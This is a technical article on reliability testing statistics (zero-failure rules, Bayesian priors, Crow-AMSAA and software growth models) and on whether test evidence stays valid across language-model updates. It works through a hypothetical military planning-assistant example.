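# Reliability growth models and the reuse of test evidence across language-model updates

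## Why does a model update put old test results in doubt?

Reliability testing estimates how often a system will fail in use from how often it fails in trials. Engineers developed its statistics for hardware and then adapted them to software, including the software that shuts down nuclear reactors, where failures are rare and very serious. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and AI agents, bring back an old problem in this field, because an organisation may test one version of a model and be running another a few months later. It can discard the earlier results and repeat the whole test, or it can look for a sound reason to keep counting them.

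In a hypothetical case, a military headquarters uses a planning assistant that runs on a commercial vendor's language model. Staff officers describe a situation and a task, and the assistant drafts a plan with routes, timings, supplies and sometimes targets. Before anyone relies on it, a test team runs it 3,000 times on tasks like those the staff will give it, and reviewers check each plan for harmful recommendations, such as a strike that ignores a hospital next to the target. After they find none, the vendor releases a new version of the model.

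The setting is realistic. In June 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, reported that in the first six months of its AI platform, GenAI.mil, more than 1.6 million of its personnel had used the platform and had deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents. The department also wants new models within 30 days of their public release, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary of the policy by the law firm Holland & Knight.

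### The terms

An *episode* is one independent test run or use of the system, which can be anything from a single prompt to a whole task. Older reliability texts call this a demand. For the planning assistant, an episode is one planning task, from the officer's request to the finished plan. The *failure probability*, *p*, is the chance that a randomly drawn episode ends in a defined failure, here a harmful recommendation.

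The population for a random draw is the *operational profile*, meaning the mix of inputs and conditions that the system meets in real use and how often each occurs. The same model can have a low failure probability for one user and a high one for another because their profiles differ. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. It would fail about 27% of the time for a user whose work resembles an even mix of the two sets, and about 13% of the time for a user whose work resembles nine parts of the easier set to one of the harder.

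The *configuration* is everything that determines the system's behaviour: the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every request), decoding settings, tools, document retrieval, filters and serving software. The test team tested a specific configuration, regardless of the model's product name.

Because the failures at issue are harmful acts, a model's *disposition* also matters. Disposition is what a model tends to do when it could act otherwise, as distinct from what it is able to do. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, where they contrast capability with propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) adds that a highly capable system can still fail because its tendencies distort its decisions. The planning assistant might overlook the hospital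 and so endanger it, or it might notice the hospital and recommend the strike anyway because the request stressed speed. A vendor's announcement that the new version reasons better is relevant to whether it will overlook the hospital, but is weak evidence about its tendency to recommend the strike anyway.

### What 3,000 clean episodes establish

If every episode fails with the same probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that n episodes in a row are all clean is (1−p)^n. Suppose the assistant's true failure probability were 1 in 1,000. The chance of a clean run shrinks as the run grows, and the team can keep testing until that chance is down to 5%. Setting (1−p)^n = 0.05 and solving for n gives the zero-failure rule:

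n = ln(0.05) / ln(1−p)

With p = 0.001 this is −2.9957 divided by −0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so the team needs 2,995 clean episodes, and its 3,000 are just enough. Any failure probability above 1 in 1,000 would make such a run even less likely, so the team can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

For small p, ln(1−p) is approximately −p, so the rule simplifies to about n = 3/p. A target ten times stricter therefore takes about ten times as many clean episodes, and supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. No number of clean episodes can establish a rate of zero. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) states that an observed rate of zero "is an estimate, not proof" that the true rate is zero.

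Regulated industries have used this kind of test. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes how the owner of a nuclear reactor offered to show, with 99% confidence, that its protection software had a failure probability of no more than 1 in 1,000. This takes 4,603 demands without a failure, and the parties settled on 5,000. All sides accepted the owner's simulator as representative of real emergencies and agreed that they could tell whether the software had responded correctly. A team that tests a language model can seldom count on having representative test cases or a reliable way to judge the responses.

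### The same result as a prior and a posterior

Bayesian statistics gives nearly the same number and offers a natural way to include old evidence. The assessor first chooses a *prior*, a probability distribution for the unknown p before seeing the new test results. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with those results to give the *posterior*, the updated distribution.

For tests that end in pass or fail, the convenient choice is the Beta distribution. Its density at p, the chance of failure per episode, is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), where a and b set the shape. The chance of r failures in n episodes is proportional to p^r × (1−p)^(n−r), so multiplying the density by this chance adds r to a and n−r to b. Under Beta(1,1), every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which is a common way to represent ignorance. After 3,000 episodes without a failure, Beta(1,1) becomes Beta(1,3001).

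Under that posterior, the probability that p is below 1 in 1,000 is 1 − 0.999^3001, or 95.03%, and the mean of p is 1/3002. Littlewood and Wright show that with the flat prior, the Bayesian requirement is always one episode lower than the classical one, so 2,994 clean episodes would have been enough.

They also argue that users want to know how likely the system is to get through its coming work without a failure, which a bound on p doesn't quite tell them. Under Beta(1,3001), the chance that the next m episodes are all clean is 3001/(3001+m), or 75% for the next 1,000 plans. So by this calculation, an assistant with no failures in 3,000 episodes still has a one in four chance of making at least one harmful recommendation in its next 1,000. This is partly because the flat prior gives a lot of weight to absurdly high failure rates. An assessor with good reasons to expect a lower failure rate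 could use a different prior, and an earlier version's test record is an obvious candidate for such a reason.

### What the inference takes for granted

Both calculations depend on the same conditions. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes the standard Bayesian approach, in which the assessor tests the software on demands chosen at random from the operational profile and models the outcomes as independent trials with one fixed failure probability.

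A team can easily overlook dependence between test episodes. If the 3,000 episodes were 300 scenarios, each run ten times, and the assistant behaved the same way in all ten runs of a scenario, the team would have only 300 independent results. The 95% bound would then be about 1 in 100, ten times worse than the one it reported. Shared documents, conversation memory and common templates can also make outcomes dependent, though usually less completely.

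The mix of test inputs has to match real use. Suppose that harmful recommendations arise only in urban operations, at a rate of 1 in 250. If urban tasks are 5% of the test and 30% of the headquarters' work, the true rate of harmful recommendations is 1 in 5,000 in the test and about 1 in 830 in real use. Zhao separates debug testing, which looks for failures with hard and suspicious cases, from acceptance testing, which imitates operation to estimate a failure rate. Results from a red team, a group that deliberately tries to provoke bad behaviour, are debug results. They can be used to calculate a failure rate only if the testers know how their sampling differed from real use and can reweight for it.

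Test evidence also depends on reviewers recognising failures. If they catch only 80% of harmful recommendations, 3,000 apparently clean episodes support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 800, rather than 1 in 1,000. That loss is tolerable, but the calculation assumes that the team knows how many failures its reviewers miss. Zhao points out that agreement among judges cannot reveal a bias that they all share, and the judge is often another language model.

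Finally, the system must stay the same, and this is the condition an update breaks. The 3,000 episodes constrain the failure probability of the old configuration. The new configuration has its own failure probability, and the formula does not relate the two. The new version could recommend something harmful once in 200 episodes without contradicting anything the test team observed.

Treating a changed system as brand new can be too lenient, because it discards past failures along with past successes. Littlewood and Wright found this when they examined a proposal to start afresh if the reactor software failed its test and needed a repair. With a flat prior and the 99% target, the software first has to pass 4,602 demands. If it fails on the 1,000th, the combined record requires 5,635 further failure-free demands after the repair, about a thousand more than a fresh start would. But their calculation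 assumes that p is the same before and after the repair, and they concede that it makes no allowance for a repair that leaves the software worse. The planning assistant's old record contains no failures, so in its case a fresh start is cautious, though it requires a lot of new testing.

### The kinds of change

"Update" covers several different events, and they leave the user knowing very different amounts.

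*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on new data, which changes its weights. If the headquarters fine-tunes the assistant on its own doctrine and past orders, it knows when the model changed and what data was used. It can normally also keep the old weights and run both versions side by side.

Vendors announce and name each new version, but customers rarely learn what changed in training. Customers also can't always keep using the old version. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a documentation page for its Claude models, sets the minimum notice before a publicly released model retires at 60 days. With only that much notice, a headquarters that needs four months for a full test would lose the old version before it had cleared the new one. How much behaviour changes between versions has to be measured.

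A provider may also change how it runs a model without changing the model's name. It may move to different chips, install new serving software, or quantize the model (store its weights at lower precision to save money). Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes from outside. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (providers' hosted copies of models) and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to the first word or word fragment of its reply. Those probabilities vary from one request to the next, so the team flagged only shifts far outside an endpoint's usual variation. In a little over four months it found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights are public, where a user might expect the most stability. The team found none in 19 OpenAI endpoints.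 Two of the providers that the researchers asked replied that they could not share details.

These detections show that outputs shifted, but not that failures became more common. At least one probably came from a superficial change in how the system splits text into pieces. Still, a user who does not monitor the endpoint would not know to question the old test.

A prompt, tool or filter can also change while the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traced a run of complaints about the company's coding assistant to three changes outside the model: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a caching bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a system-prompt instruction to keep answers short. The instruction had gone through several weeks of internal testing without a visible regression. One evaluation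 showed a 3% drop only when engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and used a broader set of tests. Since a developer with full access to its own system can miss the effect of one instruction for weeks, a customer has little reason to accept a "minor" prompt edit without retesting.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) adds further reinforcement learning and distillation (training one model to imitate another) to the list. Some changes occur outside the configuration. If the headquarters moves to a different theatre of war, the operational profile changes, and so does p. If the team replaces its reviewers, the measured rate may change while the true rate stays the same.

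### Two routes to reuse

Under IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, a record of past use counts as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, call this too severe. They grant that a small change can radically reduce reliability, but they think this is rare and conclude that the old record remains relevant, though somewhat less so. It is hard to say how much less. Their view that such drops are rare also comes from experience with conventionally engineered systems, and it may not hold for language models.

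Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discuss both of the remaining statistical routes, one of which is to fit a reliability growth curve. *Reliability growth* is the fall in a system's *failure intensity*, the expected number of failures per unit of testing at a given moment, as testing finds faults and engineers fix them. An analyst fits a curve to the history of failures across successive versions and estimates current reliability from the end of the curve. In their example, a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total test time grew from 6,380 to 74,364. Test results from old versions still count here because they establish the trend. The method assumes that the changes are mostly successful repairs,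 which is a strong assumption about a vendor's retrained model. It also needs a record of failures, and the planning assistant has had none of the kind that matters, so an analyst cannot yet fit a curve.

The other option is to include the old results in the prior. If the headquarters believed that the new version had exactly the same failure probability as the old one, it could start from Beta(1,3001) and claim a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence without any new episodes. If it believed that the old record had no bearing on the new version, it would start from Beta(1,1) and need 2,994 new episodes to make the same claim. Any defensible prior probably lies between these two, and choosing it requires judging how alike the versions are. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that no convincing measure of similarity between software products existed.

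## How does the Crow-AMSAA model measure improving reliability?

The reliability growth curve that US defence engineers use most often came from a pattern in test records. In 1964 the engineer J. T. Duane studied generators, hydro-mechanical devices and jet engines that their makers were still improving. For each system he divided the number of failures so far by the test time so far, and plotted this average failure rate against test time on logarithmic axes. The points lay close to a straight line sloping downwards, so every tenfold increase in test time cut the average rate by about the same factor.

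Duane thought a slope of −0.5 would fit every system, meaning that ten times as much testing would cut the average failure rate to a little under a third. The Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), usually called MIL-HDBK-189C, lists a range of slopes from later programmes, from −0.23 to −0.53 for systems whose use is measured in hours or miles and from −0.27 to −0.64 for missiles.

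Duane's line also did not account for chance, so an analyst could not say how far a handful of failures might have deviated from the true trend. Larry Crow of the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) addressed this in the 1970s by treating failures as random events whose rate follows Duane's line on average. His method, Crow-AMSAA, went into the first edition of the handbook in 1981.

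### The curve and its two parameters

Duane's line makes the average failure rate up to time t equal to λt^(−α), where α is the steepness of the slope. Multiplying by t gives the expected number of failures so far. With β written for 1 − α, this is:

expected failures by time t = λt^β

The derivative of that expression is the failure intensity at time t:

ρ(t) = λβt^(β−1)

Engineers usually measure t in hours or miles, but t can also be a count of episodes. According to ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, a help page for reliability software, the model suits one-shot items when reliability is high and there are many trials. The intensity is then very close to the probability that the next episode fails.

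The parameter λ sets the scale of the failure intensity, and β determines whether it rises or falls. When β is below 1, the intensity falls as testing goes on, which is reliability growth. When β equals 1, the intensity is constant, and the model reduces to the fixed failure rate on which the zero-failure rule is based. When β is above 1, the intensity rises and the system is becoming less reliable. β is also the ratio of the current intensity to the average over the whole test, so if β is 0.5, the system now fails at half its average rate.

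Crow modelled the failures as a *nonhomogeneous Poisson process*. In any Poisson process, the numbers of failures in separate stretches of testing are independent, and each number varies around its expected value according to the Poisson distribution. "Nonhomogeneous" means that the rate of failures can change over time.

To fit the curve, suppose that a test stops at a preset time T after F failures, at times x₁ to x_F. The logarithm of the likelihood of that record is:

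F ln λ + F ln β + (β − 1) Σ ln xᵢ − λT^β

The maximum-likelihood estimates are the values of λ and β that make this as large as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = F/T^β, which makes the fitted curve end at the actual number of failures. Doing the same for β, and substituting that value of λ, gives:

β = F / Σ ln(T/xᵢ)

A failure early in the test adds a large logarithm to the sum, which lowers β. A failure just before the end raises β because it adds one to F and almost nothing to the sum.

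### Five failures in 1,000 episodes

Suppose the planning assistant went through a 1,000-episode development test before its clean run of 3,000 episodes. Whenever it made a harmful recommendation, engineers adjusted the system prompt or a filter and then resumed testing. These failures occurred at episodes 20, 60, 150, 320 and 610.

| Episode of failure, x | 1,000/x | ln(1,000/x) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50.00 | 3.912 |
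| 60 | 16.67 | 2.813 |
| 150 | 6.67 | 1.897 |
| 320 | 3.13 | 1.139 |
| 610 | 1.64 | 0.494 |

The logarithms add up to 10.26, so β is 5/10.26, or about 0.49, and λ is about 0.17. The average failure rate over the test is 5 in 1,000, or 1 in 200. The current intensity is β times that average, or about 1 in 410.

The model keeps the early failures but gives them less weight, so the five failures count as 2.4 in the estimate of the current rate. The fitted trend discounts the early results together, so an analyst doesn't have to decide which ones are out of date.

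With few failures, the formula tends to overestimate β. Multiplying the estimate by (F − 1)/F corrects this on average. Here the factor is 4/5, which gives a β of 0.39 and a current rate of about 1 in 513. The team could defend either the original or the corrected rate, and the gap between them is small compared with the uncertainty in both.

Crow calculated multipliers that turn the estimated number of episodes per failure into a confidence interval. For five failures and 90% confidence they are 0.352 and 4.517, so the interval for the current failure rate runs from 1 in 1,850 episodes to 1 in 144, a factor of nearly 13. If the team had assumed a constant failure rate, the same five failures would have given an interval from about 1 in 508 to 1 in 95, a factor of about five. The growth model's interval is wider because the team has to estimate the trend in the failure rate as well as its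 current level.

Under a rule in the Department of Defense handbook, analysts who combine growth tests of several subsystems first convert each one into an equivalent test of an unchanging design, with half as many failures. By this rule, the assistant's record is equivalent to about two and a half failures in 1,026 episodes of an unchanging system.

The record is better evidence that the assistant improved than it is of the current failure rate. The 90% interval for β runs from 0.19 to 0.89, so it excludes 1, the value for a constant rate. But a decision to use the system depends on the current rate, and one more failure would change that estimate a good deal. If the assistant had failed once more, at episode 990, β would have been 0.58 and the estimated current rate 1 in 285.

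The team could also have ignored the curve and counted only the 390 failure-free episodes after the last fix. By the zero-failure rule, those episodes show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 130. The pessimistic end of the growth interval, also a 95% bound, is 1 in 144. In this example, modelling all 1,000 episodes therefore does little more to rule out a high failure rate, and mainly changes the central estimate.

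The accuracy of that central estimate depends on why the failures became rarer. The calculation uses only the times of the failures, so it would give the same answer if the engineers had fixed nothing and the failures had become rarer only because the testers started with the hardest tasks. The Department of Defense therefore wants growth tests to reflect the system's expected use. It also warns that temporary fixes inflate the estimate, and gives the common example of testers who stop using a device they know will fail so that the test can continue. The planning assistant's testers would be doing the same if they left out urban tasks until a better filter was ready.

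### Checking the fit

For exact failure times, the standard check is the Cramér–von Mises test, which compares the observed failures with the pattern that the model predicts. If the model is right, raising each xᵢ/T to the power β should spread the failures roughly evenly between 0 and 1. Using the bias-corrected β, the test statistic is:

C = 1/(12F) + Σ [(xᵢ/T)^β − (2i − 1)/(2F)]²

In the example, the transformed failure times are 0.22, 0.33, 0.48, 0.64 and 0.82, and the ideal positions are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The statistic is 0.041, below the critical value of 0.160 that ReliaSoft lists for five failures at the 10% significance level, so the analyst has no reason to reject the model. With only five failures, however, many other patterns would also pass, and the test cannot distinguish successful repairs from a shift towards easier tasks.

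If testers know only how many failures occurred in each interval, they can use a chi-squared test instead, as long as the expected number of failures in each interval is at least five. An aircraft example in the Department of Defense handbook has 49 failures in 100 flight hours, recorded at inspections every 20 hours. The counts were 13, 16, 5, 8 and 7, and β was 0.753. The second interval had 16 failures where the model predicted about 10, but the statistic was 5.5, below the critical value of 7.8, so the test did not reject the model. Even with 49 failures, the test can miss quite a large departure from the curve.

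### Systems that pass or fail

Missiles and other one-shot systems either work or fail on each trial, and if failures are common, treating trials as continuous time becomes inaccurate. The discrete version of the model keeps the learning curve but gives each successive design a failure probability of its own. If design i has Nᵢ trials, and Tᵢ is the total number of trials up to and including that design, its failure probability is:

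fᵢ = (λTᵢ^β − λTᵢ₋₁^β) / Nᵢ

The numerator is the number of failures that the curve predicts during design i's trials. In a worked example from the Department of Defense, four successive designs failed 5 times in 14 trials, 3 in 19, 4 in 15 and 4 in 20. The raw failure rates are 36%, 16%, 27% and 20%, while the fitted rates fall with each design, from 33% to 23%, 21% and 19%. The model uses data from neighbouring designs to estimate each rate, but it also attributes the second design's low failure rate to chance, because a learning curve cannot represent a design that is better than its successor.

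The department's advice for sparse data applies to the reuse of old tests. When there are too few failures to check the fit, it suggests pooling all the trials and calculating a simple failure rate, which here would be 16 in 68, or 24%. The department considers this a conservative estimate for the final design because it assumes that design is at least as reliable as each earlier one. If a change has made the system worse, pooling makes it look more reliable than it is.

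An analyst also has to decide when a design counts as new. In principle any change creates a new one, but the department starts a new configuration only when a significant change, or enough small ones, makes the failure rate obviously different. This rule is too loose for a language model, because even a small prompt edit can matter.

### Why one curve covers one test phase

A *test phase* is a stretch of testing under stable conditions. Engineers may fix some faults during the phase and save the rest for a break afterwards. If they fix each fault soon after it appears, the failure intensity falls in many small steps, and a smooth curve describes it well. But installing twenty fixes during the break may lower the intensity in one large step, which a smooth curve cannot describe.

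Suppose the planning assistant had failed at episodes 40, 80, 120 and 160, engineers had installed a much better filter at episode 200, and the remaining 800 episodes had no failures. Before the filter, the assistant failed once every 50 episodes on average. Fitting a single curve to the whole record gives a current failure rate of 1 in 606 episodes, which is an artefact of fitting a gradual trend to a sudden change. In this case the Cramér–von Mises test detects the problem, because the statistic is 0.193, above the 10% critical value of 0.155 for four failures.

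For this reason, the Department of Defense designed its tracking model for use within a single phase and restarts time at zero in each new phase. It lets analysts combine phases if the model fits the combined data adequately. Planners also draw one smooth curve across a whole development programme, but this curve shows the improvement they hope for, not an estimate from test results.

Planners can carry a curve over from one phase to the next, with a jump for the delayed fixes, if the test environment and the engineering effort stay the same. The department accepts a completely new curve only if the test environment is different enough to introduce a new set of failure modes, or if the engineering effort amounts to a new programme. A vendor's retraining of a language model may well amount to a new programme, in which case the old curve would not carry over to the retrained model.

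### Projecting the effect of fixes

Between test phases, engineers have changed the system but nobody has tested the result. The last point on the tracking curve is the *demonstrated reliability*, which is based on test data for the system before those changes. *Projected reliability* is an estimate for the changed system that combines the test data with engineers' judgements of how well their fixes will work. An organisation that wants to claim a level of reliability for a new version before testing it needs something like a projection.

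The calculation starts by sorting failures by *failure mode*, the mechanism that causes them. Engineers will fix B-modes but leave A-modes alone. The Department of Defense gives commercial off-the-shelf components as a typical source of A-modes. If a headquarters buys its language model from a vendor, any failure it cannot correct with prompts, filters or fine-tuning comes from an A-mode.

Fixes seldom work completely, which limits how far they can reduce the failure rate. The *fix-effectiveness factor* is the fraction by which a fix reduces the rate of its failure mode, so a factor of 0.7 leaves 30% of the original rate. In past defence programmes the average was 0.70, and programme averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.85, though the department notes that software fixes may do better. If B-modes account for 95% of the initial failure rate and the average fix removes 70% of a mode's rate, finding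 and fixing every B-mode would leave 33.5% of the initial rate, roughly a threefold improvement. The Crow-AMSAA curve has no such limit, and when β is below 1 its intensity keeps falling towards zero for as long as testing continues.

The simplest projection multiplies each B-mode's failures by the fraction that its fix is expected to leave, adds the A-mode failures and divides by test time. This is too optimistic. Modes that have caused no failures yet contribute nothing to the total, so the calculation treats them as though engineers had already found and fixed them with the same success as the others. Crow's first projection model, the AMSAA-Crow Projection Model, adds a term for them:

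projected intensity = A-mode rate + remaining rate of the fixed B-modes + d × h(T)

Here d is the average fix-effectiveness factor, and h(T) is the rate at which new B-modes are still appearing at the end of the test. The analyst estimates h(T) from when each B-mode first occurred.

In a simulated example in the Department of Defense handbook, a system failed 42 times in 400 hours, or about once every 9.5 hours. Ten failures came from A-modes and 32 from 16 different B-modes. The simple calculation projects 22.4 hours between failures after the fixes, and including the extra term lowers the projection to 14.8 hours.

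That model requires engineers to postpone every fix until the end of the test. *Crow Extended* also handles programmes where some fixes are made during the test. It starts with the demonstrated failure intensity from the tracking curve, subtracts the contribution of the failure modes awaiting a fix, and adds back the part of that contribution expected to remain after the fixes, plus the allowance for undiscovered modes. In the handbook's example, with 56 failures in 400 hours, the demonstrated time between failures is 7.71 hours and the projected time is 10.82. That gain depends entirely on the fixes' average assessed effectiveness of 0.72. If each fix were only half effective, the projected time would be about 9.5 hours.

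The *AMSAA Maturity Projection Model*, or AMPM, treats the initial rates of B-modes as random draws from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive quantities, instead of estimating each rate separately. It fits that distribution to the times at which modes first appeared. The modes found by time t account for a fraction bt/(1 + bt) of the initial B-mode failure intensity, where b is a fitted constant that governs how quickly discoveries slow down. With b at 0.01 per hour, 400 hours of testing would have found the modes responsible for 80% of it. Because AMPM tracks first appearances, a sudden improvement from a batch of fixes does not distort its fit as it would distort a Crow-AMSAA curve.

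All of these projections assume that attempted fixes introduce no new failure modes. That can be reasonable when an engineer replaces a bracket, and the next phase of testing will show whether it was, but it is much harder to defend when a language model is retrained. Engineers also estimate the effectiveness factors largely by judgement, and a customer who does not know what the vendor changed has little basis for an estimate.

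### The 2015 review

The Pentagon asked the National Research Council, then part of the US National Academies, to examine its use of these models. The resulting report, *Reliability Growth* (2015), reaches a different conclusion about each of the models' three main uses.

The panel accepts growth models for planning how much testing a new system will need. So little is known at that stage that no method is clearly better, and experience with similar systems can suggest a plausible β. The panel also accepts them for tracking current reliability across tests, provided analysts check the assumptions. But it doubts that they track reliability any better than ordinary regression when they are used only to fit a curve, which it thinks is often the case.

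The panel does not support using growth models for forecasting without comprehensive validation, which it expects would usually show that the models fail beyond the very near future. The five-failure example illustrates why. The best-fitting curve reaches a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 after about 5,700 episodes. If the expected total is kept at five failures, the assistant has already reached that rate with β at the low end of its 90% interval, but will need about a billion episodes with β at the high end. The panel makes an exception for failing programmes, where an estimate of the highest reliability that fixes could achieve may show that only a major redesign will help.

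The panel objects to combining tests mainly because growth models generally treat design improvements as "the sole change between successive developmental testing events". If engineers test a system in the cold, fix the faults they find, and then test it in the heat, its measured reliability may fall even though the design has improved. Moving from the laboratory to the field can have the same effect. So can adding functions, if the new parts add more failures than the repairs remove. The National Research Council also describes failures caused by changes to a separate system that the tested one connects to. A planning assistant that calls a vendor's model is exposed to much the same problem.

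The panel also objects that the Crow-AMSAA curve rises smoothly, even while engineers are changing nothing, whereas real reliability improves in steps, when they install a fix. Models that track individual failure modes avoid this problem, but they need fix-effectiveness factors, which are matters of judgement. When a programme has fallen well short of its target, the panel gives little credence to a projection that relies on those judgements to make up the shortfall.

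Defence programmes often miss their reliability targets. The National Research Council reports that half of the 52 major systems the Pentagon's test office evaluated for Congress between 2006 and 2011 missed their reliability thresholds, and none was cancelled. The share of operational tests of major systems that met reliability requirements had already fallen from 41% between 1985 and 1990 to 20% between 1996 and 2000.

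Those numbers compare programmes with their requirements, so they do not directly measure how accurate the growth models were. Comparing results with planned growth curves is less precise but more informative about the models. The National Research Council reports that systems have too often had far more failures in their first development test than planners expected, sometimes more than planners had allowed for in the entire test programme. In other programmes, estimated reliability levelled off well below target while testers kept finding new failure modes.

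The panel mainly blames weak initial designs and inadequate efforts to improve them, rather than errors in the statistics. Its recommendations therefore put more emphasis on reliable design before testing starts. Where a growth model's assumptions remain in doubt, the National Research Council recommends that officials check whether a different model would change an important decision.

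## Do successive language-model versions fit a reliability growth curve?

To draw one growth curve through successive versions of a language model, an analyst would count episodes instead of hours and harmful outputs instead of breakdowns, and would treat prompt edits, new filters and retraining as the engineering repairs. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) proposes much the same translation but also warns that test evidence expires when the model changes. These two positions are hard to combine, because a growth curve relies on failures that happened before the changes.

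Engineers have been fitting growth curves to ordinary software since the early 1970s, and their experience is the nearest precedent.

### Growth models for software

The Jelinski-Moranda model of 1972 treats a program as containing a fixed but unknown number of faults, N. Each fault adds the same amount, φ, to the failure rate, and engineers remove exactly one fault after each failure. Tian (2023), in *Software Reliability and Safety*, a set of lecture slides, gives the failure rate before the i-th failure as:

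zᵢ = φ(N − (i − 1))

The failure rate stays flat between failures and drops by φ at each fix. If the planning assistant began with ten faults, each causing a failure once in 2,000 episodes, it would fail once in 200 episodes at first, once in 400 after five fixes, and never after the tenth.

The Goel-Okumoto model of 1979 is a smooth version of the same idea. Like Crow-AMSAA, it is a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, but its expected number of failures by time t levels off:

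μ(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here a is the expected total number of faults and b is the rate at which testing uncovers each remaining one. The failure intensity is b times the expected number of faults left, so it falls much faster than a Crow-AMSAA curve once most of the faults are gone. A maximum-likelihood fit of the Goel-Okumoto model to the assistant's five failures in 1,000 episodes gives a total of 5.09 faults and a current failure rate of about 1 in 2,600. Crow-AMSAA gave 1 in 410 for the same data, and five failures are too few to show which model is right.

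Both software models assume that every fix works and creates no new faults. Models of *imperfect debugging* allow a fix to fail or to create new faults. If each fix creates r new faults on average, then removing N original faults and all the new ones takes N/(1 − r) fixes. If r is 0.2, that is 25% more fixes, and if r is 1, the program never improves. Measuring r is difficult, partly because engineers tend to retest repaired code less thoroughly than they tested the original, as Wood (1996) points out in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, a study of the computer maker Tandem.

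### What Tandem found

Wood fitted Goel-Okumoto curves to the system tests of parts of four software releases from Tandem, which sold computers to businesses that needed them to run continuously. Wood then compared the number of remaining defects each curve predicted with the number found in the first year of use.

| Release | Found in the first year of use | Predicted by the curve |
|---|---|---|
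| 1 | 34 | 33 |
| 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 20 | 23 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 and 3 combined | 28 | 33 |

Three of the four predictions are close, but the one for release 2 is eight times too high. Wood explains that release 2 was a preliminary version that very few customers used, and that release 3 was nearly the same software with some additions. The combined prediction comes from a two-stage model. It fits one curve to the failures before the new code was added and another to the failures after, then adjusts the failure times to what they would probably have been if the new code had been there from the start.

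Wood says these adjustments followed from differences visible during testing, but also that the bad prediction for release 2 prompted a closer look. The combined result is therefore weaker evidence than the other three. Wood also concedes that Tandem had to modify the data or the technique for each release.

The choice of growth model made a large difference. For release 1, nine models fitted to the same test data predicted between 102 and 462 total defects. The Goel-Okumoto model predicted 133 and the true total was 134, but an analyst could not have confirmed the prediction's accuracy until a year later.

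Tandem's results also bear on whether episodes can replace hours as the measure of testing. Wood's predictions were good when he measured testing in processor time and poor when he counted test cases. For release 3, he predicted 132 total defects from test cases and 84 from processor time, and the actual total was 81. Some of Tandem's test suites ran 100 tests in an hour, while some single tests took 24 hours and were more likely to find a defect. Counting episodes has the same problem if one is a quick question about fuel and the next is a full campaign plan. Drawing episodes at random from the operational profile, rather than running all the short tasks first, evens this out.

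Wood started each release's curve from zero, except for the combined pair. Tandem's good predictions therefore support using growth curves within a release, but they provide little evidence for carrying a curve across releases.

### The sceptical view

The National Research Council concludes that growth models have "at best, limited use" for predicting the reliability of software in development. Its main reason is that corrections sometimes introduce new defects, so reliability often does not rise steadily. *Good enough reliability models*, a post on the blog The Shape of Code, argues that there is too little data to show that any one model predicts consistently better than the others. Nearly all the data behind the models came from systems built in the 1960s and 1970s.

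Huynh (2026), in *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, distinguishes the shape of a fitted curve from the shape of the underlying trend. An analyst can describe the fitted curve correctly and still be wrong about how the failure rate is changing. In 200 difficult simulated failure histories, a standard style of inference gave a single definite answer about the number of bends in the trend only 22 times, and 11 of those answers were wrong.

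### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a closer comparison to language models than Tandem's software is, because they rely on machine learning and their developers keep updating them during road tests. California requires developers to report *disengagements*, the occasions when the car or its safety driver ends autonomous mode. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted eight growth models to Waymo's 528 disengagements over 51 months of testing.

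They tested the predictions of all eight models before trusting any of them. After each disengagement, they compared the distance each model had predicted to the next one with the distance the cars actually drove. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. *Recalibration*, which adjusts a model's predictions using the pattern of its past errors, removed much of this bias. Most of the adjusted models then agreed on a median of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. This is probably the best result for growth curves across updates of a machine-learning system, and it depended on having data from hundreds of failures.

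Other analyses found growth at only some companies. Pan and colleagues studied 479 disengagements at four developers between December 2017 and November 2019. The rate per mile fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% at Pony AI, and was flat at Zoox. Waymo's fell by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts were too erratic to distinguish this from no change. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) used records from individual vehicles and also found growth at some of the four developers.

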